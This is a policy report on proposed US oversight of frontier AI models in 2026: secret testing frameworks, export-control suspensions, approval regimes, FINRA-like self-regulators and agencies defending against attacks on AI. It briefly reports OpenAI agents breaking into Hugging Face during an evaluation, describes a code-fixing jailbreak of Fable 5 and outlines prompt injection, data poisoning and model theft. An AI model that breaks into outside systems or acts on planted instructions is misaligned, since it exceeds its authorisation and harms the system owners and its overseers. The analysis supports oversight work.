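An official confirmed that the administration had finished the framework by its August 1 deadline but gave no details of the contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified. The framework itself wasn't, but the White House didn't publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that open-source developers were largely left out.

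On September 9, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 27 other organizations sent Trump a letter asking him to release the White House framework for testing AI models (ARI, 2026). The signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress. They accepted that some parts might have to stay confidential, but argued that a process known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies' models. They also wanted Congress to see the framework before writing its own rules. The framework was still unpublished the next day, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

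Keeping the tests secret makes them harder to game, but the government can publish the procedure without helping anyone attack a power grid. A small company that wants to take part needs to know how to apply, how long the review lasts, who decides and whether it can contest the decision.

### The suspension of Fable 5

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic received an export control directive covering Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. The company had to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, including those in the United States and its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, it disabled both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

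Anthropic said the letter cited national security authorities but gave no specific concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak that consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. It said it had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known weaknesses, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same ones without a jailbreak. The government may have had evidence that it didn't share.

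The warning came from outside the government's testing program. Sexton writes that another company found the jailbreak and alerted officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations. Sexton also cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had talked to officials. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic but also sells its own AI models. The administration later lifted the restrictions without explaining why or describing any changes that had made the model safer. It also pressed OpenAI over a release in mid-2026 before relenting.

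The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls. Export controls were a poor fit for the problem because a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal and a foreign one. The directive protected against American criminals only because Anthropic chose to suspend access for everyone. A rule aimed at the danger could have required Anthropic to block the jailbreak technique or to suspend only the model's work on code.

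The government might sometimes need to act on incomplete evidence, because a delay of a few days could be harmful if criminals were already using a jailbreak. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce do this, but only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Such a finding would have been hard to justify if Anthropic's account of the evidence is right. Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe models, provided that it comes from a statute and rests on "technical facts".

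The episode also gave developers a reason to be wary of sharing evidence. Anthropic had let government testers examine Fable 5 before launch, but this didn't protect it from action by other officials. OpenAI's comparable model stayed on sale. The government may have had a sound reason for treating them differently, but without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether it acted on security grounds or out of hostility to Anthropic.

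### The September accord

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page agreement with Trump, who called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the agreement calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and mentions possible future laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the agreement only "a start".

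On December 3, the companies and the administration's AI task force set the first deadlines, according to *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026). The companies are to hire external safety auditors by December 31. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January. Companies may therefore choose their auditors before settling the standards those auditors will apply. The accord has no legal penalties, and as of November the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance.

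### Approval on the model of the Food and Drug Administration

A drug company can't market a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The company must show that the drug is safe and effective, and it loses money until its evidence is adequate. A tester that can't block a release has to find a danger and then persuade the developer to respond. The AI Now Institute, a research organization that compared drug regulation with AI regulation, considers control over market entry the main source of the FDA's strength. The FDA can also ban people who falsify records from working in the industry and stop suspect imports at the border.

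Drug approval depends on a sequence of trials. In Phase 1, researchers usually give the drug to a few dozen people to look for serious side effects and find a suitable dose. They then test it on up to several hundred patients in Phase 2, and on hundreds or thousands in Phase 3. Before the large trials begin, the company and the FDA normally agree on an endpoint, which is the measure of success. For a cancer drug, it might be how long patients live compared with those on the usual treatment.

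This procedure doesn't transfer well to AI. A frontier model has no single purpose, so a trial has no natural endpoint. A reviewer could test the model's skill at hacking, but would still have to decide how much skill is acceptable in a model that also helps defenders. A model also has no equivalent of a dose that reviewers can increase gradually. A trial with 100 careful users may be a poor guide to what happens when 100 million people use the model, because one person who finds a jailbreak can share it with everyone.

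Release to trusted partners is the closest AI has to a trial phase. Anthropic first gave its Mythos model to a small group that included banks and large technology companies, then added 150 organizations in June. But these partners used the model to find flaws in software, and nobody had to follow a common protocol or report results to a regulator. The government could make such releases more like trials by requiring partners to record failures and deciding beforehand what results would delay the next stage.

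An approval could also go out of date as quickly as a certificate does, whereas a pill made next year should have the same ingredients as the one the FDA approved. The FDA already faces this problem with medical devices that contain AI. It lets manufacturers submit a plan describing future changes and how they will test them, and then make those changes without a new application. That works for software that reads one kind of scan, but a frontier developer would have much more trouble listing in advance what its next update might do.

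The AI Now Institute cites a 2022 estimate that fees from applicants paid for 65% of the FDA's work. The agency negotiates those fees with the drug industry every five years and reports to companies on whether it met its deadlines, which gives the companies leverage. An AI regulator could charge fees without negotiating them. Courts may also defer less to a new agency than they did to the FDA, because since 2024 they no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Congress would therefore need to state the regulator's powers plainly.

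### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a testing program in the Energy Department, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories and has experience handling secrets. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Anthropic's December disclosure about its training, that threshold would exclude most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, though perhaps not the largest ones.

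A developer would have to take part in the program before deploying such a model, and hand over material such as its code, training data and model weights if the department asked. The department would run classified tests, including attempts to get around safeguards, and give the developer a report. The department would also have about a year to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

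The penalty for deploying a model without taking part would be at least $1 million a day. That minimum is less than half a percent of Anthropic's daily revenue at its October run rate, but the actual penalty could be much larger. A year of violations would cost at least $365 million, the FRONTIER Act's maximum fine for a year without an IVO.

The bill bans deploying a model without participating in the program, but a developer that cooperated fully and received an alarming report could apparently still release the model. The program would give the government much better information than CAISI gets, but unlike the FDA, it couldn't refuse approval unless Congress later added that power. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse on January 3, 2027 if it isn't passed by then.

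### Third Way's proposal

Sexton would require every new frontier model to pass a safety review before release. CAISI could do the reviews, or the government could license IVOs to do them. Sexton criticizes the FRONTIER Act for not requiring anyone, public or private, to judge whether a model is safe before it is released.

| | June 2026 framework | Risk Evaluation Act | Third Way, with CAISI as the gate |
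|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified level of cyber capability | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations | Frontier models, defined by both training and capability |
| Tester | Federal agencies, with the NSA setting the threshold | Energy Department | CAISI |
| Participation | Voluntary | Mandatory before deployment | Mandatory before release |
| Effect of a bad result | None specified | A report to the developer, with no clear power to refuse | The developer can't release the model |

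CAISI has some advantages over an IVO. It doesn't depend on a developer's fees, it can get classified information more easily, and it is in the same department as the bureau that handles export controls. An IVO might work faster and be harder for the White House to influence. But under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary of Commerce would still decide whether to block a model, so hiring private assessors wouldn't remove politics from the decision.

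According to the memo, the aim is not to give the government a standing veto, since it already has one. But a mandatory review that can fail a model is also a veto. Sexton's plan would change how officials use it. They would evaluate every frontier model instead of reacting to a telephone call, explain their decisions as openly as practicable, and put time limits on them.

### Delay, political control and scarce expertise

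Delay is the most common objection to a public gatekeeper. The FDA aims to finish a standard review of a new drug in about ten months. If a developer finished a model every three months, it could have three newer ones waiting before the first review ended. Sexton acknowledges the problem, citing a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in 2026 after years of use in Europe and Asia. Delay can also reduce safety, for example if hospitals have to wait for a model that would find flaws in their software. Giving trusted defenders early access would help.

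A 30-day limit is far more manageable, but a mandatory law would have to settle what happens when the reviewers don't finish in time. If the developer could then release the model, an understaffed agency would approve models by default. If the developer had to wait, budget cuts could block new models without anyone deciding to block them. A reasonable compromise would allow release to trusted partners on day 31 and require a written reason for holding the model back from the public any longer.

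Political control is harder to fix with a deadline. A president who can hold back any frontier model could use that power to punish a critic or help a friend, and the Fable 5 episode makes this concern more than theoretical. The episode also weakens the case for the status quo, because the government suspended a model without a licensing law. Published criteria, written reasons and quick court appeals would make abuse harder, but they would not stop a president from appointing a compliant agency head. The SEC's replacement of most of the PCAOB's board suggests that formal separation from the government gives limited protection.

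CAISI also couldn't do the job at its present size. Suppose six developers each submitted four models a year. A $10 million budget would allow about $417,000 per review if CAISI did nothing else, but it already has other work, including testing foreign models. That amount is within the range Brundage and colleagues give for their lowest level of assurance, which wouldn't detect concealment. Sexton wants at least $100 million a year, enough for about $4.2 million per review. Even with that budget, CAISI might not attract good staff, because developers can outbid almost any government salary. A later plan for an industry-funded self-regulator is attractive partly because it would allow more flexible pay.

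A review at release would also miss problems that occur earlier. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, and a ban on releasing unapproved models wouldn't have stopped them. Reviewers would need to examine a model while the developer was still training and testing it, which would take more staff and deeper access than a 30-day check.

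## An industry-funded self-regulator modelled on FINRA

A testing unit on a federal budget can't match developers' salaries, and the president can redirect or close it. In the summer of 2026, Google, the head of Google DeepMind and the US Treasury secretary all backed versions of an AI oversight body that would avoid these limits. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organization that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organization (SRO), which means it writes and enforces rules for its own industry under government supervision.

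### How FINRA works

Almost any firm that trades shares or bonds for the American public has to join FINRA, and a firm that FINRA expels has to stop doing so. FINRA's more than 3,000 member firms fund it through fees based partly on their revenue, trading and staff size. It gets no money from Congress and doesn't have to use government pay scales.

FINRA drafts rules on matters such as how brokers advertise and what they must know about a customer before recommending an investment. The SEC normally has to approve a rule before it takes effect. It can also "abrogate, add to, and delete from" a self-regulator's rules, although Thomas (2026) notes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that the SEC rarely edits them.

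FINRA's examiners inspect member firms and visit the riskier ones more often. Most firms settle when examiners find a violation. A firm that contests the finding gets a hearing and can appeal the result to a FINRA council, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 industry governors. A public governor can't have a material business relationship with a member firm, while an industry governor must work with one or have done so recently.

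This structure has not always produced good regulation. Allen Stanford's fraud cost investors about $7 billion. A committee of FINRA's own board found in 2009 that FINRA's predecessor had received credible warnings about the fraud several years before it collapsed. The predecessor had the legal power to examine Stanford's brokerage but didn't follow up effectively.

### The electric grid's version

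In August 2003 a blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Power companies had written their own reliability standards, but following them was voluntary. Congress responded in 2005 by authorizing a self-regulator with binding standards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) now writes the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. The commission can order NERC to propose a standard on a particular subject, but it can't write the standard itself, even if NERC's proposal is poor.

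Electricity users ultimately pay for NERC through charges on the companies that supply them. Thomas wants to fund an AI regulator in a similar way, through the companies that supply computing power.

### Four proposals for AI

Thomas, who has worked in technology startups and at the White House budget office, first suggested an AI version of FINRA in April 2026. Google adopted the idea in a white paper in June and called its version a "FARO". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote in a personal essay on July 14 that he wanted the body running before the end of the year.

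Three days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan (*US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, reprinted by Claims Journal, 2026). The plan was reportedly meant to satisfy both Wall Street firms worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks and AI companies frustrated by the government's improvised restrictions on new models, such as the suspension of Fable 5. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet seen it.

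| | Google and Hassabis | Bessent plan | Thomas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | The federal government | The SEC, according to Bloomberg | A new agency built from part of CAISI |
| Who runs it | Hassabis wants a board of independent technical experts | Not public | A board with an independent majority and elected industry members |
| Who pays | The industry | Undecided | Suppliers of computing power, who pass on the cost |
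| Participation | Voluntary at first, later a condition of US deployment | Not public | Mandatory |
| Testing | Up to 30 days of review before release | Undecided | Every covered model must pass before deployment, even for internal use |

Accounts differ on who would supervise Bessent's regulator. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, describes it as reporting to a Treasury official instead of the SEC. This matters because the SEC already supervises several self-regulatory organizations and would have less to learn than a Treasury official.

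Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella, who rarely agree, all praised Hassabis's plan. Their support could mean that the plan is sensible or that it suits large companies, and the short versions of it leave out most of the details needed to tell which. Thomas's design is much more specific.

### Membership and supervision in Thomas's design

Any company with a model trained using at least 10^26 operations would have to join the SRO. The supervisor could change the threshold or replace it with a test of capability, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets officials only raise its threshold. The supervisor could also designate a company that had clearly organised its business to avoid the rules. Thomas keeps these decisions away from the SRO because its members would have an interest in deciding who must join to their own advantage.

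Thomas considers several possible supervisors and finds problems with each. The SEC has the most experience overseeing SROs, but lacks the experts and security clearances needed to judge tests for cyber and biological threats. A new independent agency could take years to set up. Thomas would therefore separate CAISI's model-testing work from NIST and build the supervisor around it, still inside the Commerce Department.

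The supervisor would not be independent of the president, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026 that the president can fire the heads of independent agencies at will. Thomas concludes that any independence has to come from the SRO's own board.

### Who would control the board

Member companies would elect the industry governors, so no company would be guaranteed a seat. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. A new independent governor would need majority support from the industry governors and, separately, from the sitting independent governors, and the supervisor could veto the choice.

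Suppose the board has seven independent governors and five from the industry. If all five industry governors opposed a rule, all seven independents would have to vote for it, because a single defection would tie the vote at six to six. To pass a rule of their own, the industry governors would need votes from two independents. The board is therefore better protected against lax new rules than against attempts to block strict ones.

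The appointment rule could weaken that protection. Three of the five industry governors could block any candidate they considered too strict. If they blocked replacements for three departing independents, industry governors would outnumber independents five to four, unless the law let departing governors stay until someone replaced them. More likely, the nominating committee would learn to nominate only people the companies will accept. Thomas wants both groups to approve candidates so that the industry respects the independents, but needing the industry's approval may make them less independent.

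Elections also dilute a company's power less when there are few voters. FINRA has thousands of members, but an AI regulator might have six or eight, some of which own shares in others. Google, for example, owns part of Anthropic. Thomas counts on the independent majority to resist voting blocs formed by companies with such ties.

It is uncertain whether a court would protect the board from the president. The PCAOB, which inspects auditors, is also legally a private corporation, but in 2010 the Supreme Court treated it as part of the government and struck down its members' job protection. The SEC appoints the PCAOB's members, whereas Thomas's governors would mostly choose their own successors. But one of Thomas's options is for Congress to name the first independent governors in the statute, which would make the two bodies look more alike.

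### The power to edit rules

Companies that had satisfied the law with one set of rules would have little reason to write more. Thomas would therefore let the supervisor request a rule on a particular subject, such as protecting models from theft, set a deadline for it, and write its own if the SRO's proposal is inadequate. Developers would have good reason to respond seriously, because they would rather draft the rule themselves than have officials do it.

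The supervisor would also have to approve every rule and could edit it, partly for a constitutional reason. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress can't let a private body make binding rules without government control, and some courts think that control must include the power to change the rules. In November 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the law behind a self-regulator for horse racing because the Federal Trade Commission could reject the self-regulator's rules but not rewrite them. Congress gave the commission that power the following month.

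An official who can rewrite any rule could use that power to punish a company or weaken a safeguard. Thomas would limit edits to subjects listed in the statute, require a public reason for each one and let courts settle disputes. But courts usually take months or years, and a frontier model may be obsolete by then.

### Enforcement

Thomas thinks earlier proposals said too little about what happens when a developer breaks a rule or disputes a test result. In this design, examiners separate from the staff who design the tests would audit how developers select data, train models and monitor them after release. Covering models for internal use would close a gap in the FRONTIER Act, which lets a company avoid most of the rules if it never releases its model.

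A disputed finding would go through these steps:

1. The staff and the developer try to agree on a fix.
2. If they can't, the SRO holds a formal hearing.
3. The developer can appeal to the SRO's board, then to the supervisor, and then to a federal court.

The SRO would impose lighter sanctions, such as extra tests for a borderline model or closer monitoring of a repeat offender. The supervisor would impose large fines and suspend models already in use. It could also act directly against a developer or penalize an SRO that neglected its duties.

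Thomas expects developers to want strict enforcement against their rivals, since each rule costs some companies more than others. This argument might hold when one company's violation gives it an advantage, but it is less convincing when all the developers share a weakness, because each would benefit if examiners overlooked it.

Developers would also have to name safety officers, who would meet in a committee with direct access to the board. The SRO could require anyone who signs off on a safety evaluation to hold a license. A safety officer who refused to sign would then have some professional backing, much as an actuary does, although the developer would still pay the officer's salary.

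### What a $1 million engineer means for the budget

Thomas uses about $1 million a year as a benchmark for hiring a good AI engineer. At that rate, CAISI's entire $10 million budget would pay for ten engineers, with nothing left for computers or rent.

Consider a regulator with these invented costs:

| Item | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| 150 engineers at $1 million each | $150 million |
| 200 other staff at $250,000 each | $50 million |
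| Computing, security and offices | $100 million |
| Total | $300 million |

This is somewhat less than the PCAOB's 2026 budget of $362.1 million, so it is a realistic amount for an industry to pay. Thomas would raise the money through a levy on the companies that provide computing power, which would pass on the cost to their customers. If those customers spent $400 billion a year on computing, the rate would be

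$300 million ÷ $400 billion = 0.075%.

A developer that spent $40 billion on computing would contribute $30 million, and a startup that spent $2 million would contribute $1,500. If six developers split the bill equally instead, each would pay $50 million, and one refusal would cost the regulator a sixth of its budget. The levy would also apply to foreign developers and people who run open models on American computers. But the law would need to count computing that companies supply to themselves, or a developer that owned its data centers could pay nothing.

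Thomas wants the statute to set a minimum and maximum rate. If spending on computing fell by half, a rate of 0.075% would raise only $150 million, just enough to pay the engineers. The regulator would need to double the rate to keep its budget, so a maximum of 0.1% would force it to cut a third of its spending. Its work might not shrink at the same pace, since models already in use would still need monitoring.

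The supervisor would approve the SRO's budget each year, so the levy, like the PCAOB's fee, would protect the SRO from Congress but not necessarily from the administration. A minimum levy rate would help if the supervisor also had to let the SRO spend the money.

### Foreign and open-weight models

Foreign developers would have to follow the SRO's rules but would get no votes or board seats. Thomas points out that foreign nationals can't get the security clearances needed for some tests, and that Congress would never let a Chinese company help write American rules.

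The method of enforcement depends on whether the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run it. If the developer keeps them private, customers reach the model through a cloud service or another intermediary. The law could ban these intermediaries from offering the model in the United States until the self-regulator had certified the version they sell.

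Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer may have no interest in American approval, so Thomas puts the duty on companies that deploy the model in the United States. The supervisor would test open models at public expense and keep a registry of those that passed. Companies could deploy only registered open models, and would have to declare, under penalty, that they had not retrained them in ways that weakened their safeguards or made them more dangerous.

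That declaration may be hard to make honestly, because retraining a model for a harmless purpose, such as summarizing medical notes, can accidentally weaken its safeguards. A careful company would need to repeat some of the safety tests. Thomas also concedes that no blocking technique will stop a determined individual from using a foreign model. The rules would mainly affect businesses, which Thomas believes account for most of the use and much of the risk. Google's white paper suggests that, in the long run, countries could test their own companies' models and recognize each other's approvals.

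### Secret findings, access and immature tests

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy accept that a body based on FINRA could work but argue that the proposals leave the hardest questions open. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser, and Duffy is at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank.

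One is money, and they compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the issuers that pay for credit ratings. A public majority on the board helps, but they warn of "composition drift", in which public members gradually acquire interests that diverge from the public's priorities. Thomas's design lets the industry block appointments, which could make this worse.

They also see a difference that the FINRA comparison hides. No FINRA examination has ever produced a finding that was itself a national security asset, but an AI regulator might discover that a model can break into power stations. Foreign spies would want to infiltrate the regulator for such findings and for its early access to every leading developer's models. It could turn into an unofficial arm of the intelligence agencies if it classified too much, but if it avoided dangerous subjects, the government might first learn about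 a capability from an adversary.

Another weakness is that developers currently decide, one release at a time, what outside evaluators see, usually under a confidentiality agreement. A mandatory SRO would fix much of this, but Google's version would be voluntary at first. The tests are also immature, which full access would not fix. Benchmarks become saturated, evaluators often don't report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate can describe a system that has since changed.

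Nguyen and colleagues would divide the work among separate organizations:

| Job | Who would do it | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Define "safe" and "tested" | A neutral standards body | Only sources outside the AI industry |
| Build shared testing tools | An engineering body such as MLCommons | AI companies |
| Evaluate the models | Public-interest institutions, for example RAND working with the Center for Democracy and Technology | Less clear, but apparently AI companies in part |

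Under this arrangement, a developer could help build the tests without deciding what counts as a pass. Developers would commit money and access for several years in the same agreement, so they couldn't quietly withdraw one while still providing the other. A small group with security clearances would use government intelligence to improve the tests, but the government would not write them. The public would see ratings, the developer would get confidential findings, and the details of dangerous capabilities would stay classified.

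The separation is an improvement on having one industry-funded body do everything, because a developer's contribution to the testing tools would give it less influence over the pass mark. But standards bodies would have to rely on the government or philanthropists for money, and Congress has given CAISI very little. Evaluators would also still depend somewhat on developers if the multiyear commitments paid for their work, although a commitment that a developer can't cancel after a bad report is much better than an annual contract.

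Because the science is immature, Nguyen and colleagues would certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring rather than a model's score on one day. Certificates would then go out of date more slowly, but, as with ISO/IEC 42001, a company could follow good procedures and still release a dangerous model. They also want seats on the body for allied governments and money for assessing effects on privacy. They expect that officials in Brussels or Tokyo would otherwise see the body's approval as an American industry stamp.

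### The case for a standards board instead

Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, rejects any federal supervisor. Gadinis argues that after *Trump v. Slaughter*, every new AI agency would answer to the White House, whichever department it belonged to. The companies already have safety frameworks, internal reviews and outside testers. Microsoft's review of sensitive uses, for instance, has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019. They lack a written standard that an independent group controls, and auditors who check that each developer follows it.

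Gadinis takes the model from accounting. Professional bodies set up an international committee for accounting standards in 1973, and for a quarter of a century it operated as an industry club. The SEC refused to recognize the committee's standards unless it reformed. In 2001 a new board replaced the committee, with full-time members who left their jobs at accounting firms and took salaries from a foundation they didn't control. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but not its standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the board's standards. The United States has its own similar board.

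This history supports Gadinis on one important point, that a private board can write technical rules that governments trust. It also shows how much governments contributed. The club reformed because it wanted something from the SEC, and even then it did so only 28 years after it was founded. Companies follow the standards because the law requires them to. The United States had an independent accounting standards board for decades before Enron collapsed, but the auditors who were supposed to apply its standards still failed, so Congress created the PCAOB.

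A standards board for AI would therefore probably need an inspector of auditors and a law that made its standards binding. If a federal agency appointed that inspector, the president would again have influence, but over the inspections rather than the content of the standards. Thomas's design gives the supervisor more control over the rules, but also gives the regulator much stronger powers over developers that break them.

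Thomas admits that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency an SRO's advantages, such as high pay and industry funding. But Congress has never done so, and it has created SROs several times. This argument is about what legislators will accept, not whether self-regulation works better.

### From a draft order to a voluntary accord

The administration drafted and internally circulated an executive order to create an SRO for developers of the most advanced models, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Thomas thinks the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary early version of the SRO, with protection from antitrust law, and could make federal agencies buy only from companies that followed the SRO's standards. Mandatory membership and binding rules would still need a statute.

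On September 14, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". This made a new regulator much less likely. Two weeks later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six companies. Trump published the text himself, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, gives the fullest account of its terms. The accord has four layers, to which the companies attached dates on December 3:

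| What the accord asks each company to have | Dates set in December |
|---|---|
| Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and stop it from hacking other systems | Roadmap by December 31; minimum internal standards by January 31 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and problems get fixed | By December 31 |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls | Hired by December 31 |
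| An independent committee of the board of directors that receives all these reports | "Aim" to meet by January 31 |

The layers resemble a bank's risk management, with internal checks, outside auditors and a board committee above them. They can catch mistakes that any one group would miss. But the same company employs the people who run the internal checks, hires the auditors and appoints the directors, so the layers are not as independent of one another as they look.

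The companies also promised to meet regularly to develop common standards. According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to. Trump told reporters that the companies understood they had to police themselves, and that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise".

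Unlike FINRA, the accord has no common rulebook, no examiners who don't work for the companies, and no penalties. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump still opposed federal legislation. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that the accord was "a start" and that the companies would do more. The grid's history gives Zuckerberg's view some support, since its voluntary standards eventually became binding, but only after a blackout.

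### Hiring auditors by December 31

The companies agreed on these dates with a White House task force on AI. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who supervised both FINRA and the PCAOB when he ran the SEC. Stan reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor on December 31, announce that it had kept its promise, and receive the first report a year later.

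The accord also leaves open who qualifies as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this kind of gap a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the AI auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, argues that rules would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both have a commercial interest, because Schellman sells AI assurance and strict entry rules would favor established firms. The economic argument is still sound, because a thorough audit costs more than a superficial one, and thorough auditors lose business if customers can't tell the difference.

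Illinois's audit requirement, which includes rules on auditors' independence, starts in January 2028, and California's register of auditors doesn't open until 2029. Until then, the six companies can decide for themselves what counts as an independent auditor under the accord.

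## Public bodies that counter attacks on AI systems and hostile uses of AI

Auditors examine how a developer runs its own systems, but outsiders also pose risks. Thieves try to copy models, and criminals and foreign governments use AI to attack banks and power companies. When governments talk about countering adversarial AI, they can mean protecting AI systems from attack, defending everyone else against AI-enabled attacks, or assessing models from rival countries.

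A hospital might need help with all three. If an attacker could take control of the hospital's AI agent by sending it an email, the agent needs protection. If criminals use AI to break into patient records, the hospital needs better network security, even if it uses no AI itself. And if it is thinking of building on a cheap Chinese model, it will want to know what that model can do and whether its safeguards work.

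### Kinds of attack on AI systems

NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a taxonomy of attacks on AI. The best-known kind alters a model's input. Clark and Hadfield reproduce an example in which an image classifier correctly labels a picture of a panda, but after a tiny change to the picture labels it a gibbon with near certainty. Attackers can do this without access to the model's inner workings, and sometimes by changing only physical objects that a camera sees.

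Poisoning happens earlier, during training. An attacker plants misleading examples in the training data, and the model learns a fault that may stay hidden until a particular input triggers it.

Hidden instructions, also called prompt injection, work because a language model can't reliably separate its user's requests from other text it reads. An agent that summarizes a web page might follow a command that someone wrote into the page.

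An attacker can also steal a model, either by breaking in and copying its weights or by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. A model trained on the answers will usually be less capable than the original, but the attacker doesn't have to break into anything.

Certifying that a system can resist these attacks is difficult. Researchers have proposed many defenses against altered inputs, but other researchers have broken some of them. A certificate could therefore become worthless if someone invents a better attack, even if the system hasn't changed.

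### What each agency can do

Several public bodies work on these problems, but none of them can order a private AI company to fix a model:

| Body | Work on AI security | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, part of NIST | Guidance, and tests of American and foreign models | None over developers |
| AI Security Center, part of the National Security Agency (NSA) | Guidance that draws on intelligence about foreign attackers | The NSA can issue binding directives for national security systems, but not for commercial AI |
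| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Warnings and help for operators of power, water and other essential services | It can order civilian federal agencies to fix weaknesses, but companies mostly cooperate voluntarily |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests of models, including their hacking ability | None over developers |

CAISI may gain some influence through government purchasing. NIST lists an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, for CAISI to support evaluations of AI during procurement. A developer could then lose sales because of a poor result. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would give CAISI a basis in law. It would also have CAISI publish tools against data poisoning and, in consultation with CISA, write a toolkit for recovering from security incidents that involve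 AI. But CAISI would still assess systems using only public or voluntarily provided information.

CISA's guidance on AI incidents is also voluntary. Its playbook sets out how companies can share information about threats to AI systems (CISA, 2025). In August 2026, a report proposed making AI an official critical infrastructure sector with CISA as its lead agency (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). The designation would give AI companies access to more federal services and tools. However, CISA isn't part of the White House's AI task force, and experts told Geller (2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*) that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

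Companies in many industries warn each other about attacks through an information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC. The administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the White House cyber office to set one up for AI, as Cybersecurity Dive reports. In February 2026 a CISA official described the project as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and didn't know when it would be finished, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). By then, a separate organization had opened in Florida under the name AI-ISAC. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using the existing centers instead. This makes sense for attacks made with AI, because a bank's security staff already report to the banking center. A poisoned dataset is a better reason for a new center, since it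 could affect AI companies that don't share one.

The government moved faster on flaws in ordinary software. In July 2026 it announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about vulnerabilities (Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had overpromised on its Gold Eagle coordination program, but that the program could help organizations decide which flaws to fix first.

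### How CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI's most detailed published results concern Chinese models. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. Anyone can download the model's weights, so CAISI could run it on rented hardware without asking DeepSeek for access. To check its setup, CAISI first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores.

The test used nine benchmarks in five subjects, and CAISI chose them before seeing the results. CAISI (2026) reports these scores, among others:

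| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a subset) |
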